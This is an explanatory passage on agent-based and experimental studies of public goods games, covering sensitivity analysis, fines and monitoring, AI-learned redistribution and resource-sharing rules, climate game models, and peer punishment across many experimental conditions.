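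The modeller runs the simulation at each setting and ranks the inputs by their effect. One common measure is the Sobol total effect, which *SSRCA* (2025) applies to agent-based models:

total effect = average variance that remains when all other inputs are fixed/total variance

Suppose theta is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.6, and the start is equally likely to be 65% or 70%. If we round the final cooperation rates to 0 or 1, only one of the four combinations gives 0, so the total variance is 0.1875. If the start is 65%, the outcome depends on theta and the remaining variance is 0.25. If the start is 70%, theta makes no difference and the variance is 0. The average of these two variances is 0.125, so theta has a total effect of 0.125/0.1875, or about 0.67. The start also has a total effect of about 0.67. The two total effects add up to more than 1 because each includes the effect of changing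 both inputs together.

Sobol analysis needs N × (number of inputs + 2) settings, where N is often a power of 2. With six inputs and an N of 1,024, this is 8,192 settings, or more than 800,000 runs if each setting needs 100 repetitions. The Morris method, which changes one input at a time from many random starting points, needs far fewer settings. By the formula in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), 20 starting points and six inputs need 140. Modellers often use the Morris method first to discard inputs that have little effect. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) describes another approach that needs relatively few runs, which combines Latin hypercube samples with rank correlations.

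The ranking of a simulation's inputs by importance may depend on the method used. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) used two methods to rank five inputs of a simulation with 200 game-playing agents. The same input ranked first under both methods for inequality and recent wealth. The rankings differed more for the kinds of games the agents ended up with, where interactions between the inputs seemed to matter.

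Tipping points make it harder to rank a simulation's inputs by influence, because a ranking over the whole range mixes groups that collapse with groups that don't. Ten Broeke, van Voorn and Ligtenberg (2016), in *Which Sensitivity Analysis Method Should I Use for My Agent-Based Model?*, compared three methods on a simulation of agents who harvest a shared resource, and found that none gave a complete picture. They recommend first varying one input at a time, over a wide range, to find out what kinds of behaviour the model can produce.

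Researchers later analysed the same simulation, first to find which inputs determined whether the population died out, and then to find which affected its size if it survived. The growth rate of the resource had the largest effect on the size of surviving populations but much less effect on survival. For a public goods game, a modeller could likewise separate the inputs that prevent collapse from those that raise contributions in groups that already cooperate.

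Any ranking of inputs also depends on the ranges the modeller chooses. An input can look important only because it varies over an unrealistically wide range, as the error rate did in Nay and Vorobeychik's simulated games. When researchers estimate several parameters from the same data, they also need to vary them together. For example, the pairs of altruism weight (alpha) and lambda that fit a 28% contribution rate in the four-player game include alpha = 0 with lambda = 0.08, and alpha = 0.4 with lambda = 0.4. Swapping the two lambdas would give rates of less than 1% and 45%, which the data would rule out. One solution is to refit the model to many random resamples of the data and use each resulting set of parameters as a whole.

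Varying the parameters doesn't test the form of the rule or other design choices. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), for instance, rewriting a player's persona in a different format cut cooperation between two language-model agents from 98.2% to 23.0%. Modellers can check these choices by running the simulation with several plausible rules. Wunder and colleagues could not have found the missing peaks by adjusting the weights in their first rules, because agents that always give the predicted amount don't jump from full contributions to zero the way people do.

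## Using simulation to compare institutional rules

A modeller can compare institutions by changing the simulated game in four ways. A fine changes the payoffs, a public list of contributors changes what people know, a right to vote or to expel someone adds an action, and sorting people into groups changes who meets whom.

A new institutional rule changes agents' behaviour in a simulation only if the agents respond to what the rule changes. The agents in Wunder and colleagues' model, for example, respond to their neighbours' contributions but not to payoffs, so even an enormous fine would leave their behaviour unchanged. Because this result would follow from the model's design, it would not be evidence that fines are ineffective.

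### When a fine makes contributing pay

In the all-or-nothing game with four players and an MPCR of 0.4, a player who contributes 20 tokens ends up 12 tokens worse off. Suppose an inspector checks each player with some probability and fines anyone who kept their tokens. A self-interested player then contributes if

detection probability × fine > (1 − MPCR) × contribution

The expected fine must therefore exceed 12 tokens. A fine of 40 is enough if the detection probability is above 0.3, but a fine of 15 is enough only if it is above 0.8. Mistakes by the inspector weaken the incentive. If the inspector catches 30% of free riders but also wrongly fines 10% of contributors, free riding raises the chance of a fine by only 20 percentage points, so the fine must exceed 60 tokens.

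Checks also cost tokens. If each check costs 5, a detection probability of 0.3 costs 1.5 tokens per player and a probability of 0.8 costs 4. When everyone complies, a large fine with few checks is therefore cheaper than a small fine with many checks.

Real players do not all comply. With altruism and error, the value of contributing becomes

value difference = −12 + 24 × alpha + detection probability × fine

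and the logit rule turns it into a probability. The table applies this to the moderately altruistic players (alpha 0.3, lambda 0.2) and the selfish, error-prone players (alpha 0, lambda 0.08) from the earlier comparison, who all contribute 28% of the time without fines. The fine is 40 tokens, each check costs 5, and the fines leave the group.

| Detection probability | Altruistic: contribute | Altruistic: average payoff | Error-prone: contribute | Error-prone: average payoff |
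|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 23.3 | 28% | 23.3 |
| 0.15 | 56% | 23.3 | 38% | 20.1 |
| 0.30 | 81% | 25.9 | 50% | 18.5 |
| 0.60 | 98% | 28.2 | 72% | 19.0 |

Fines raise contributions in both populations, but they make the error-prone one poorer, because its members keep making mistakes and being fined for them. Someone who looked only at the cooperation rate would recommend fines for both. Earnings also depend on what happens to the money collected. If the organisers shared the fines equally across many such groups, the error-prone players would average 24.5 tokens at a detection probability of 0.3, slightly more than with no fines.

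### Who will pay for monitoring

So far an outsider has done the checking. Powers, Ekárt and Lewis (2018), in *Modelling enduring institutions*, ask when self-interested members of a group would do it themselves. In their model, each member decides whether to contribute and whether to monitor others. Contributing pays when

share of members who monitor > cost of contributing/(members each monitor checks × fine)

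Suppose a group has 100 members. Contributing costs 20 tokens and adds 32 to a fund that everyone shares, the fine for not contributing is 40, and each monitor checks five people at 5 tokens per check. At least 10% of members must then monitor. This calculation leaves out what contributors get back from their own contribution, which is only 0.32 tokens in a group of 100 but would be 8 in a group of four.

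The monitors need to be paid, because ten of them each spend 25 tokens on checks. In the first version of the model, members can choose to pay a separate tax to fund them, but nobody does. The tax is itself a social dilemma, because everyone benefits equally from the monitoring whether or not they pay. As a result, there are no monitors, and nobody contributes.

In the second version, the group takes the monitors' pay out of the common fund before dividing it. Full cooperation can then last if

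share of fund spent on monitoring > (cost of a check × cost of contributing)/(value of a contribution × fine)

In the example this is (5 × 20)/(32 × 40), or 7.8%. The fund holds 3,200 tokens when everyone contributes, and 7.8% of that is 250 tokens, which exactly covers the ten monitors' costs.

Some spending above this minimum may be useful as a safeguard, although Powers and colleagues call all of it wasteful. At 7.8%, monitors break even only if everyone contributes, so a few free riders would make monitoring unprofitable. Doubling the share would support enough monitors even if half the members stopped contributing. The group would also need to spend more than the minimum if monitors could not coordinate. Ten monitors who picked people independently would check about 40% of members instead of 50%, and 14 would be needed to check half.

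If nobody in a group contributes, the fund is empty and the group can't pay monitors. It can escape this state only if at least 10% of members monitor without pay at first. Powers and colleagues suggest that the group should start by promising monitors a large share of the fund, so that even a few contributions repay some of the monitors' costs, and reduce the share once cooperation is established.

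The model also gives a reason not to make every contributor a monitor. In the example, 100 monitors would spend 2,500 tokens on checks and receive 250. Models of peer punishment, in which individuals punish at their own expense, support the opposite conclusion, because cooperation spreads more easily in them if contributing and punishing go together.

### What agent-based models add to the equations

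The evolutionary model of Powers and colleagues calculates what each strategy earns and assumes that people copy the more profitable ones. Its equations show that no combination of fines and costs can make the voluntary tax work. Even after many runs, an agent-based simulation could show only that no such combination had been found.

However, the individuals in an evolutionary model consider only their current payoff, so none of them would monitor without reward in the hope of later benefits. The agents in an agent-based model can plan ahead, remember, bargain or hold a grudge. Powers and colleagues recommend using both kinds of model, equations to find critical values and simulation to explore behaviour that the equations leave out.

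Much of the agent-based work on lasting institutions builds on Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had governed themselves, some of them for up to 1,000 years. She identified eight principles that the lasting ones tended to share:

- clear boundaries around the resource and its users
- rules that suit local conditions
- a say for users in changing the rules
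- monitors who are users or answer to them
- sanctions that grow with the offence
- cheap ways of settling disputes
- freedom from outside interference in making rules
- for large systems, layers of smaller organisations within bigger ones

In some of her cases, monitoring takes almost no effort. Where farmers take turns using irrigation water, the next farmer in line is already waiting and will notice if the current one exceeds their turn.

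Powers and colleagues describe three simulations based on these principles. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis turned the first six into formal rules for agents sharing a resource. When the agents obeyed the rules on how much to take, the first three principles were enough for the institution to survive for 500 time steps. When agents could cheat, the institution also needed monitoring, graduated sanctions and dispute resolution. In a simulation by Lewis and Ekárt, occasional pardons helped, because agents who are still learning break rules while they try things out. Kurka and Pitt found that when monitoring was costly, applying only some of the permitted sanctions was more cost-effective than applying them all.

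*Simulating Dynamics of Institutions* (Ale Ebrahim Dehkordi, 2024) starts from seven centuries of records of European commons, in which rules changed often, then stayed stable, then changed often again. In simulations built to explore this pattern, commons lasted longer when their members met often and relied less on sanctions, apparently because they kept adjusting the rules. A second model linked greater wealth inequality to less cooperation. Simulations like these can show that an explanation is able to produce the historical pattern, but different assumptions might produce it too.

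### Agents that vote on their own punishment

In *Social preferences in the public goods game*, Bühren, Haarde and colleagues (2023) let simulated agents choose the fine. They used EconSim, a framework for building economic simulations, to copy an earlier experiment with people. Agents play in groups of five with an MPCR of 0.3, and each agent receives 100 tokens. Under mild punishment, anyone who gives less than 100 tokens pays a fine of 50, and every member pays a fee of 5 to run the system. Under severe punishment, the fine is 90 and the fee is 20.

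Detection is certain, so the earlier condition is easy to apply. Giving everything costs 70 tokens, which is more than the mild fine but less than the severe one. A selfish agent should therefore free ride under mild punishment and contribute under severe punishment. The mild fine can still influence people who are partly willing to give, because anyone who would have given at least 29 tokens anyway loses less by raising their contribution to 100 than by paying the fine.

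The agents learn by trial and error which contributions bring them the most utility, and sometimes copy one another. Their utility combines up to five motives: their own payoff, equality, earning more than others, the good of the group, and giving for its own sake. The table shows average contributions and payoffs for groups of each type after learning, and the institution they most often voted for.

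| Agents | No punishment | Mild | Severe | Usual vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 (earn 100) | 1 (earn 45) | 100 (earn 130) | Severe, 82% |
| Middle cooperators | 56 (earn 128) | 93 (earn 132) | 100 (earn 130) | Mild, 78% |
| High cooperators | 94 (earn 147) | 98 (earn 132) | 100 (earn 130) | None, 80% |
| Competitive | 0 (earn 100) | 0 (earn 45) | 2 (earn −7) | None, 100% |

No single institution is best for every group. The severe fine leaves selfish agents much better off, but it costs high cooperators 17 tokens each and leaves competitive agents, who would rather lose money than fall behind someone else, much worse off.

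The experimental results with people were much less extreme. Groups of low cooperators earned 108 tokens without punishment, 101 with mild punishment and 106 with severe punishment, and they contributed only 84 under severe punishment. A designer who relied on the simulation with selfish agents would have expected severe punishment to raise earnings by 30 tokens, but it lowered them slightly. Bühren and colleagues added the competitive type to account for this, so its fit to the low cooperators is not an independent test.

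The agents' votes resembled those of people who knew from the start how much the others in their group had given in an earlier game. People without that information often chose institutions that lowered their earnings. The agents did not have this information either, but they had 1,500 rounds to learn about the institutions before their first vote, while the people played only 24 rounds in all.

### Changing the target and who sees what

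Another simulation changed both the payoffs and the flow of information. It used a threshold game, which economists also call a step-level public good. Seven agents each had 5 tokens to keep or contribute, and all received 15 if at least three contributed. The agents decided one after another, seeing only what their neighbours in a network had already done. The researchers tried all 230 networks that can connect seven agents.

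The selfish agents each contributed only if 15 tokens times their chance of making the difference came to more than 5 tokens. They assumed that anyone whose choice they couldn't see would contribute with probability 50%. An agent that has seen no choices makes the difference if exactly two of the other six contribute. The chance of that is 23%, so contributing is worth only 3.5 tokens and the agent refuses. An agent that has seen two neighbours refuse needs exactly two of the remaining four to contribute. The chance of that is 37.5%, so contributing is worth 5.6 tokens and the agent contributes.

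This explains why an easier target did not always help. In one well-connected network, groups succeeded 63% of the time with a target of three. With a target of two, an agent had to see three refusals before contributing, so contributions started later and fewer groups succeeded. With a target of four or more, no agent ever judged it worthwhile to contribute first, so every group failed. Across the 230 networks, groups did better when more agents were connected and worse when some had many more neighbours than others. These two features accounted for 84% of the variation in success.

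The advice for designers depends heavily on the choice rule. In the well-connected network, groups never succeeded if agents assumed a 30% or 70% chance of others contributing instead of 50%. More seriously, these agents start to contribute because they have seen others refuse, whereas most people in public goods experiments give less when others give less. Suri and Watts found no significant effect of network shape when people played a linear game, although shape might matter in a game with a target.

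### When unequal endowments help

An institution may also decide how to divide the initial endowments. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) compared equal and unequal endowments in 16 treatments with nearly 1,700 students in Beijing. In the two-player games, each pair played at least 20 rounds and received 48 tokens per round, split either 24 and 24 or 36 and 12. Players could also differ in productivity, the factor that multiplied their contributions.

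In the linear games, pairs earned the most when the more productive player also had the larger endowment. These pairs contributed about 70% of their tokens, the same as equal pairs, but more of the tokens came from the more productive player. Both players gave everything in 43.5% of rounds. When the less productive player had the larger endowment, contributions fell to about 55% and both players gave everything in only 18.3% of rounds.

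In the threshold games, each player received 20 tokens if the pair's multiplied contributions reached a target, which they could reach if each gave half of their endowment. Unequal endowments lowered earnings even when the more productive player had the larger endowment. The players may have disagreed about what was fair, since someone with 36 tokens can argue that both should give the same amount, while someone with 12 can argue that both should give the same fraction. Many pairs gave too little or too much in the early rounds. Groups of four showed the same contrast between linear and threshold games.

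Inequality therefore helped only when it matched productivity and returns were close to linear. A designer relying on a simulation fitted only to linear games could have concentrated resources on the most productive members of a group facing a threshold, which would have had the opposite of the intended effect.

### Learning a redistribution rule from people's votes

In all these studies, researchers compared a few rules they had chosen. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) instead used a computer to search for a rule that people would vote for. Four players took part in a ten-round public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. One "head" player received 10 coins a round, and three "tail" players each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. The rule determined how the multiplied contributions were divided among the players.

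The researchers started with three familiar rules. Strict egalitarian division gives everyone the same share, as in the ordinary game. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times their own contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund according to the fraction of their endowment each player gave. Suppose the head player gives 5 of 10 coins and each tail player gives all of their 4. The fund grows to 27.2 coins, which the rules divide as follows.

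| Rule | Head player receives | Each tail player receives | Head player's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player would have done better by keeping all 10 coins. In a first experiment with 756 people, tail players learned to contribute under this rule, but head players did not increase their contributions. Contributions fell over time under strict egalitarian division and rose under the libertarian rule, which removes the dilemma but keeps the inequality.

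The search for a better rule had four steps. First, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate human players, using data from about 4,000 earlier participants. Each network used everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts so far to calculate the probability that a player would next contribute each number of coins from 0 to 10. The researchers checked and tuned the networks on 384 new people.

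Second, they modelled voting. In pilot data, the best predictor of a vote was how much a player had received under each rule relative to their endowment. They used a logistic formula to convert the difference in this relative payoff between two rules into a probability of voting for one of them.

Third, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train another neural network, the designer, to divide the fund among the virtual players in ways that won more of their votes against a rival rule. The designer had no memory, so it could respond to the current round's contributions but not to what a player had done in earlier rounds. Fourth, the researchers tested the resulting rule on real people, added the new data to the training set and repeated the process.

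In the final tests, new groups played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a competing rule, in random order, and then voted on which to play again for money. Each rule's chance of being played again equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

| Rival rule | Votes cast | Share for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
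| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on selfish virtual players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned rule pays people according to the fraction of their endowment they gave, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. The liberal egalitarian rule was its strongest rival, first in simulated votes and then in people's votes. The learned rule's lead was small, and it disappeared when endowments were most unequal (47.4% of the vote, not reliably different from half).

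The comparison with selfish virtual players is the best evidence that the model of human behaviour mattered. Koster and colleagues trained a second designer in the same way, but on virtual players who had learned to maximise their own earnings. With unequal endowments, this designer paid mostly the three tail players, who are the majority. Real head players quickly stopped contributing, which left everyone with less, and even the tail players did not give the rule enough votes to win. With equal endowments, the two designers produced almost identical rules and received almost identical votes, so assuming selfishness did no harm in that case.

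The human referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They responded less than the designer did to what people contributed, and gave too little to tail players who had contributed generously. They also had far less practice.

A rule can win a vote without being fair or efficient. It could win by serving a majority at the expense of a minority, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge, and a group with several rich players and one poor one might vote for a very different rule. Participants also learned the rules by playing under them, and might have voted differently if they had only read a description.

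### Sharing a stock that can run out

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), the designer instead learned to maximise players' total earnings from a resource that could run out. The pool starts with 200 units. Each round, the rule allocates some of them to four players, who choose how many to return and keep the rest. Returned units grow by 40%, up to the pool's limit.

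Neither of the two obvious rules worked well. Equal shares encouraged free riding, and the pool usually collapsed. Allocating in proportion to what each player last returned permanently excluded players who returned nothing, because they then received nothing and had nothing to return. Of 40 groups who played under proportional allocation, 60% still had at least one active player after 40 rounds, but none still had all four players active.

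Under the learned rule, 65% of 40 groups reached the last round, and all four players were still active in more than half of those. Players' total earnings were about 150% higher than under proportional allocation. Earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient (0 means perfect equality) of just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4. The learned rule was more generous when the pool was full, and it temporarily excluded players who returned little. Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitated this behaviour, and players preferred it to the original.

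Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, review similar work on auctions and taxes. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) moves the common-pool problem to large networks and distils the learned policy into readable rules based on the size of the resource and how many neighbours a player has. Its simulated players follow evolutionary dynamics instead of imitating human data, so it is unknown how people would respond to these rules.

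### Modelling the wrong dilemma

A rule that works in simulation can fail in the world because the modeller chose the wrong game. Suppose a policy protects lone cooperators by raising their payoff, S, from 0 to 2. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, a player still gains by exploiting a cooperator. In a stag hunt, where T = 3 and R = 5, nobody wants to exploit a cooperator, and the only obstacle is the fear of cooperating alone. The same policy then makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does.

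Researchers disagree about which of these games climate change resembles. *The Strategic Dynamics of the Anthropocene* (Banihashemi, Storm and Barfuss, June 2026) tries to settle the question with data. It models the world as two blocs that learn from their payoffs, and assumes that global CO2 emissions are proportional to how much the blocs defect. It fits ten versions of the model to annual emissions from 1850 to 2022, varying the game and whether the blocs are identical.

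The prisoner's dilemma with different blocs fitted best among the models that could be compared directly. The stag hunt and "harmony", a game with neither greed nor fear, fitted badly. The result was ambiguous for "chicken", in which players are greedy but would rather cooperate alone than have both defect. Two quite different sets of parameters fitted the same history, and one of them behaved much like the prisoner's dilemma.

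The choice of game changes the policy advice. In the prisoner's dilemma, a 20% change in the larger emitter's greed changed projected emissions for 2023–2100 by up to 26.4%, while a 20% change in its fear changed them by only 1%. In the stag hunt, greed had almost no effect, but fear changed emissions by 21.9%. Banihashemi and colleagues therefore prioritize penalties and cleaner technology for the dominant emitter, followed by support for vulnerable countries.

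The evidence against the stag hunt is weaker than the fit suggests. The model ties emissions to defection at a constant rate, so the low emissions of 1850 count as near-complete cooperation, even though the world then had far fewer people and little industry. Agents who start by cooperating in a stag hunt have no reason to stop, so that game could hardly have produced the later rise in emissions. The data also do little to distinguish greed from fear, since a version of the model that set the two equal fitted almost as well as the best one.

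### When people change with the rules

Every comparison of institutions assumes that something about people stays the same when the rules change. A forecast based on habits people formed under the old rules may fail because the new rules create new habits. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who raised it in 1976 against the models governments used to forecast the effects of policy.

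For the moderately altruistic players in the first table, the model predicts that a fine of 40 with a detection probability of 0.15 will raise the contribution rate from 28% to 56%. But if these players treat the fine as a price for keeping their tokens and stop caring about the others, alpha falls from 0.3 to 0 and only 23% contribute, fewer than with no fine at all. A modeller could not have predicted this change in alpha from data collected before the fine.

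In the asymmetric games, the fitted parameters changed with the rules. Wang and colleagues simulated players who respond to each other and dislike unequal contributions, and estimated how strong that dislike is. In the linear games, the best fit gave no weight to equal amounts and a weight of 14 to equal fractions. In the threshold games, the best weights were 18 for equal amounts and 94 for equal fractions, although many other combinations fitted about as well. Using the same two weights for all ten two-player treatments gave a worse fit and overestimated how often unequal pairs would reach the threshold.

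One way around the problem is to let simulated people learn afresh under each rule. *The AI Economist* trains a simulated government to set taxes, with agents who adapt whenever the policy changes. This makes the learning unstable, because the government and the agents keep changing each other's incentives. The agents' adaptation is also only as realistic as their goals. In the redistribution study, the selfish virtual players also adapted but still led to a rule that people rejected.

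The better reply is that experiments can vary the rules. In the common-pool study, the virtual players learned from people who had played under many rules between equal and proportional allocation. The researchers then tested the learned rule, which fell outside this range because it responded to the size of the pool and temporarily excluded people. The virtual players' earnings, inequality and survival closely matched those of real groups under both the new rule and the old ones.

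Koster and colleagues conclude that such a model could in theory evaluate any new mechanism for this game. However, they tested only rules that divided a pool among four strangers who could not talk, vote during play or punish one another. They also used their virtual players to predict that games under the learned rule would last 271 rounds on average, but no real group played more than 40.

Errors in the model are more dangerous when searching for the best rule than when comparing a few. A designer that tries thousands of rules will tend to find those that exploit the virtual players' mistakes, for example by paying them less than any real person would accept. The winning rule will then look better in the simulation than it is. The votes of new participants are therefore stronger evidence than the virtual votes that the designer learned to win.

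Researchers can check for this before they recommend anything by holding out all the data from one institution, as Nay and Vorobeychik did with whole games, and testing the model on it. The test is most informative when the held-out institution differs in kind from the others, such as a vote when the rest are fines.

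## When peer punishment helps or harms: a test across 360 conditions

The simulated fines came from an authority that applied one rule to everyone. In peer punishment, the players decide whether to spend some of their own earnings to reduce someone else's. Most researchers accept that this usually raises contributions, but they disagree about whether it leaves groups better off, because both the punisher and the target lose tokens.

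In a common version of peer punishment, each token spent on punishment takes three from the target, so the group loses four. In the four-player game with an MPCR of 0.4, each contributed token adds only 0.6 tokens to the group's total. The group therefore breaks even only if each token spent on punishment raises contributions by about seven tokens, now or later. Punishing is itself a social dilemma, like paying a voluntary tax for monitors, because only the punisher pays for it.

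### Early results on both sides

In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues added costly punishment as a third option in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players cooperated more when they could punish, but their average payoff did not rise. According to Harvard University's *Punishment doesn't earn rewards* (2008), the five highest earners among the 104 students never punished, and the lowest earners tended to punish most often. This doesn't prove that punishing lowered their earnings, because someone who keeps meeting defectors will earn less and also have more reason to punish.

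An experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton, summarised by the University of Nottingham in *The benefits of punishment* (2008), suggested the opposite. Groups of three with an MPCR of 0.5 played either 10 or 50 rounds. Punishment was moderately harmful over 10 rounds but highly beneficial over 50. In the long games the threat of punishment was usually enough, so players rarely had to punish. A ten-round experiment includes the losses while players establish cooperation but misses most of the later benefit.

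Punishers in that experiment were anonymous and had one chance to punish per round, which made revenge difficult. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested whether this mattered. In that study, 120 students in Melbourne played the four-player game for 30 rounds. Some groups could not punish, others could punish anonymously once per round, and in a third set of groups players saw who had punished whom and could keep retaliating. The table shows averages per player for rounds 16 to 30. The last column follows from the other two, because without punishment a player's average earnings would be 20 plus 0.6 times the average contribution.

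| | Contribution (of 20) | Earnings | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.5 | 22.7 | – |
| Anonymous punishment | 14.8 | 27.7 | 1.2 |
| Punishment with retaliation | 12.5 | 24.3 | 3.2 |

Anonymous punishment made no difference to earnings in the first 15 rounds, but raised them significantly in the last 15. When players could retaliate, some got into feuds, and their groups did not earn significantly more than groups without punishment. But earnings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of punishment either. With only ten groups in each treatment, it remains uncertain how much, if at all, retaliation lowered earnings.

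### Punishing the people who contribute

Some people also punish those who contribute as much as they do or more, which economists call antisocial punishment. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same ten-round game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens in eight of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
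|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the effect was only weakly statistically significant in some of them, and had no significant effect in the other five. Contributions with punishment ranged from 29% of the endowment in Athens to 90% in Boston, a much wider spread than without it. Behaviour without punishment was a poor predictor of its effect. For example, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston when punishment was not possible, but only a little over half as much when it was.

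The cities differed most in how much people punished contributors, which is called antisocial punishment. Average contributions were lower where antisocial punishment was more common, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Revenge seems to be one motive, because people punished contributors more in the round after they had been punished themselves. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where residents were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging.

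These correlations do not show whether antisocial punishment lowers cooperation or low cooperation leads to antisocial punishment. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) describes an experiment that varied the share of cooperators and found more antisocial punishment when cooperation was high. Low cooperation is therefore unlikely to cause antisocial punishment, although some other difference between societies could still cause both.

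*Punishment strategies across societies* (2021), a later analysis of the same 16 cities and an Israeli sample, divides participants into four types. Some contributed and never punished, some contributed and punished free riders, some punished anyone who gave either more or less than they did, and a few punished only contributors. Groups cooperated more when a larger share of their punishers were contributors who punished free riders. The increase came mainly from contributors giving more, rather than from free riders reforming. A simulation in which punishment works only by deterring free riders would leave out this increase among contributors.

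### Varying 14 features at once

By 2026, researchers had published more than 2,500 papers on punishment in these games, according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026). Most experiments varied only one or two features, so their results were hard to combine. One team might find that game length matters and another that group size does, but neither would know which matters more or whether the effect of one depends on the other. Meta-analyses like the one by Jin and colleagues cannot fully solve this problem because laboratories differ in many ways at once.

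Alsobay and colleagues instead varied 14 features under a single set of procedures. Their preprint, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), describes the design in full.

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Group size | 2 to 20 players |
| Length | 1 to 30 rounds |
| MPCR | 0.06 to 0.7 |
| Contribution type | Any amount, or all or nothing |
| Framing | Coins start with the player (opt-in) or in the fund (opt-out) |
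| Communication | Chat or no chat |
| Others' earnings | Visible or hidden |
| Identity of those who punish or reward | Revealed or hidden |
| Total number of rounds | Known or unknown |
| Punishment | Available or not |
| Reward | Available or not |
| Cost of one unit of punishment or reward | 1 to 4 coins |
| Coins deducted per coin spent on punishment | 1 to 4 |
| Coins granted per coin spent on reward | 0.5 to 1.5 |

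Each player received 20 coins per round and always saw what the others had contributed before deciding whether to punish. Each experiment paired a game with punishment and a game without it, with the other 13 features kept the same.

The study had two waves. In the learning wave, 3,618 people played under 320 conditions, generally with one group per condition. The researchers spread these conditions evenly over the possible combinations, because they could learn more about interactions from many different conditions than from repeated runs of a few. In the validation wave, 3,482 other people played 20 new, randomly drawn combinations, each with and without punishment. These 40 conditions had 8 to 12 usable groups each. The 7,100 participants made 147,618 decisions, including 15,471 punishments.

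### Comparing welfare across different games

The usual measure of efficiency, a group's earnings as a share of what full cooperation would bring, makes different games hard to compare. If nobody contributes, a group has an efficiency of 0.5 when the multiplier is 2 but only 0.25 when it is 4. Alsobay and colleagues therefore used normalised efficiency:

normalised efficiency = (group's earnings − earnings if nobody contributes)/(earnings if everyone contributes − earnings if nobody contributes)

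The two benchmarks assume that nobody punishes or rewards. In the four-player game they are 20 and 32 tokens per player, so a group that earns an average of 26 has a normalised efficiency of 0.5. The late-round earnings in Melbourne give efficiencies of 0.22 without punishment, 0.64 with anonymous punishment and 0.36 with retaliation. A group's efficiency can fall below 0 if its members punish heavily and contribute little, and rewards can raise it above 1.

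In a linear game without punishment or rewards, normalised efficiency equals the share of the endowment that players contribute. When players can punish each other, any amount by which efficiency falls below that share is the cost of punishment.

### More cooperation, less money

| | Learning: without punishment | Learning: with punishment | Validation: without punishment | Validation: with punishment |
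|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 73% | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| Normalised efficiency | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Punishment raised average contributions in both waves but lowered average efficiency. The estimated loss was 0.089 in the learning wave (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.151) and 0.043 in the validation wave, where the interval just includes zero (−0.001 to 0.087). In the learning wave, efficiency with punishment was 0.17 below the contribution rate, so punishing used up roughly a sixth of the possible gains from cooperation. This fraction is approximate because some groups could also reward each other.

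These online groups had less to gain from punishment than the students in Melbourne, because they already cooperated so much without it. In the four-player game, raising contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment would gain each player only 0.84 tokens per round. That gain disappears if each player spends one token on punishment every five rounds. Over the whole Melbourne experiment, anonymous punishment raised contributions from 5.2 to 13.5 tokens. This gained each player 5 tokens per round, enough to cover about six times as much punishment.

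The effect of punishment on efficiency varied widely around the average across conditions. In the learning wave, it ranged from a 43% gain (0.56 to 0.80) to a 44% loss (0.78 to 0.44). In the validation wave, it ranged from a 29% gain (0.63 to 0.81) to a 44% loss (0.72 to 0.40).

The extremes probably overstate the true range. Because most learning conditions had only one group, Alsobay and colleagues sorted the conditions into 20 clusters of similar games and compared averages within each. The cluster with the 44% loss contained just 13 groups, and its standard error was so large that the true effect could have been zero. The 43% gain is more certain. In both waves, only about a third of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences in the effect of punishment. The rest was chance, which exaggerates the highest and lowest estimates. Still, statistical tests across both waves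 show that the effect varied between conditions by more than chance would explain.

### Predicting the effect in new conditions

To test whether these differences were predictable, the researchers trained five statistical models on the 150 learning pairs in which both games were usable. They then used the models to predict average efficiency with punishment in the 20 validation experiments. They chose the ordinary measure of efficiency because human forecasters find it easier to understand.

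For each experiment, the models and the human forecasters received the features of the game and the efficiency of groups that had played it without punishment. They were in the position of someone who knows how well a group is doing now and is deciding whether to introduce punishment. Someone designing an institution from scratch would not have that efficiency figure.

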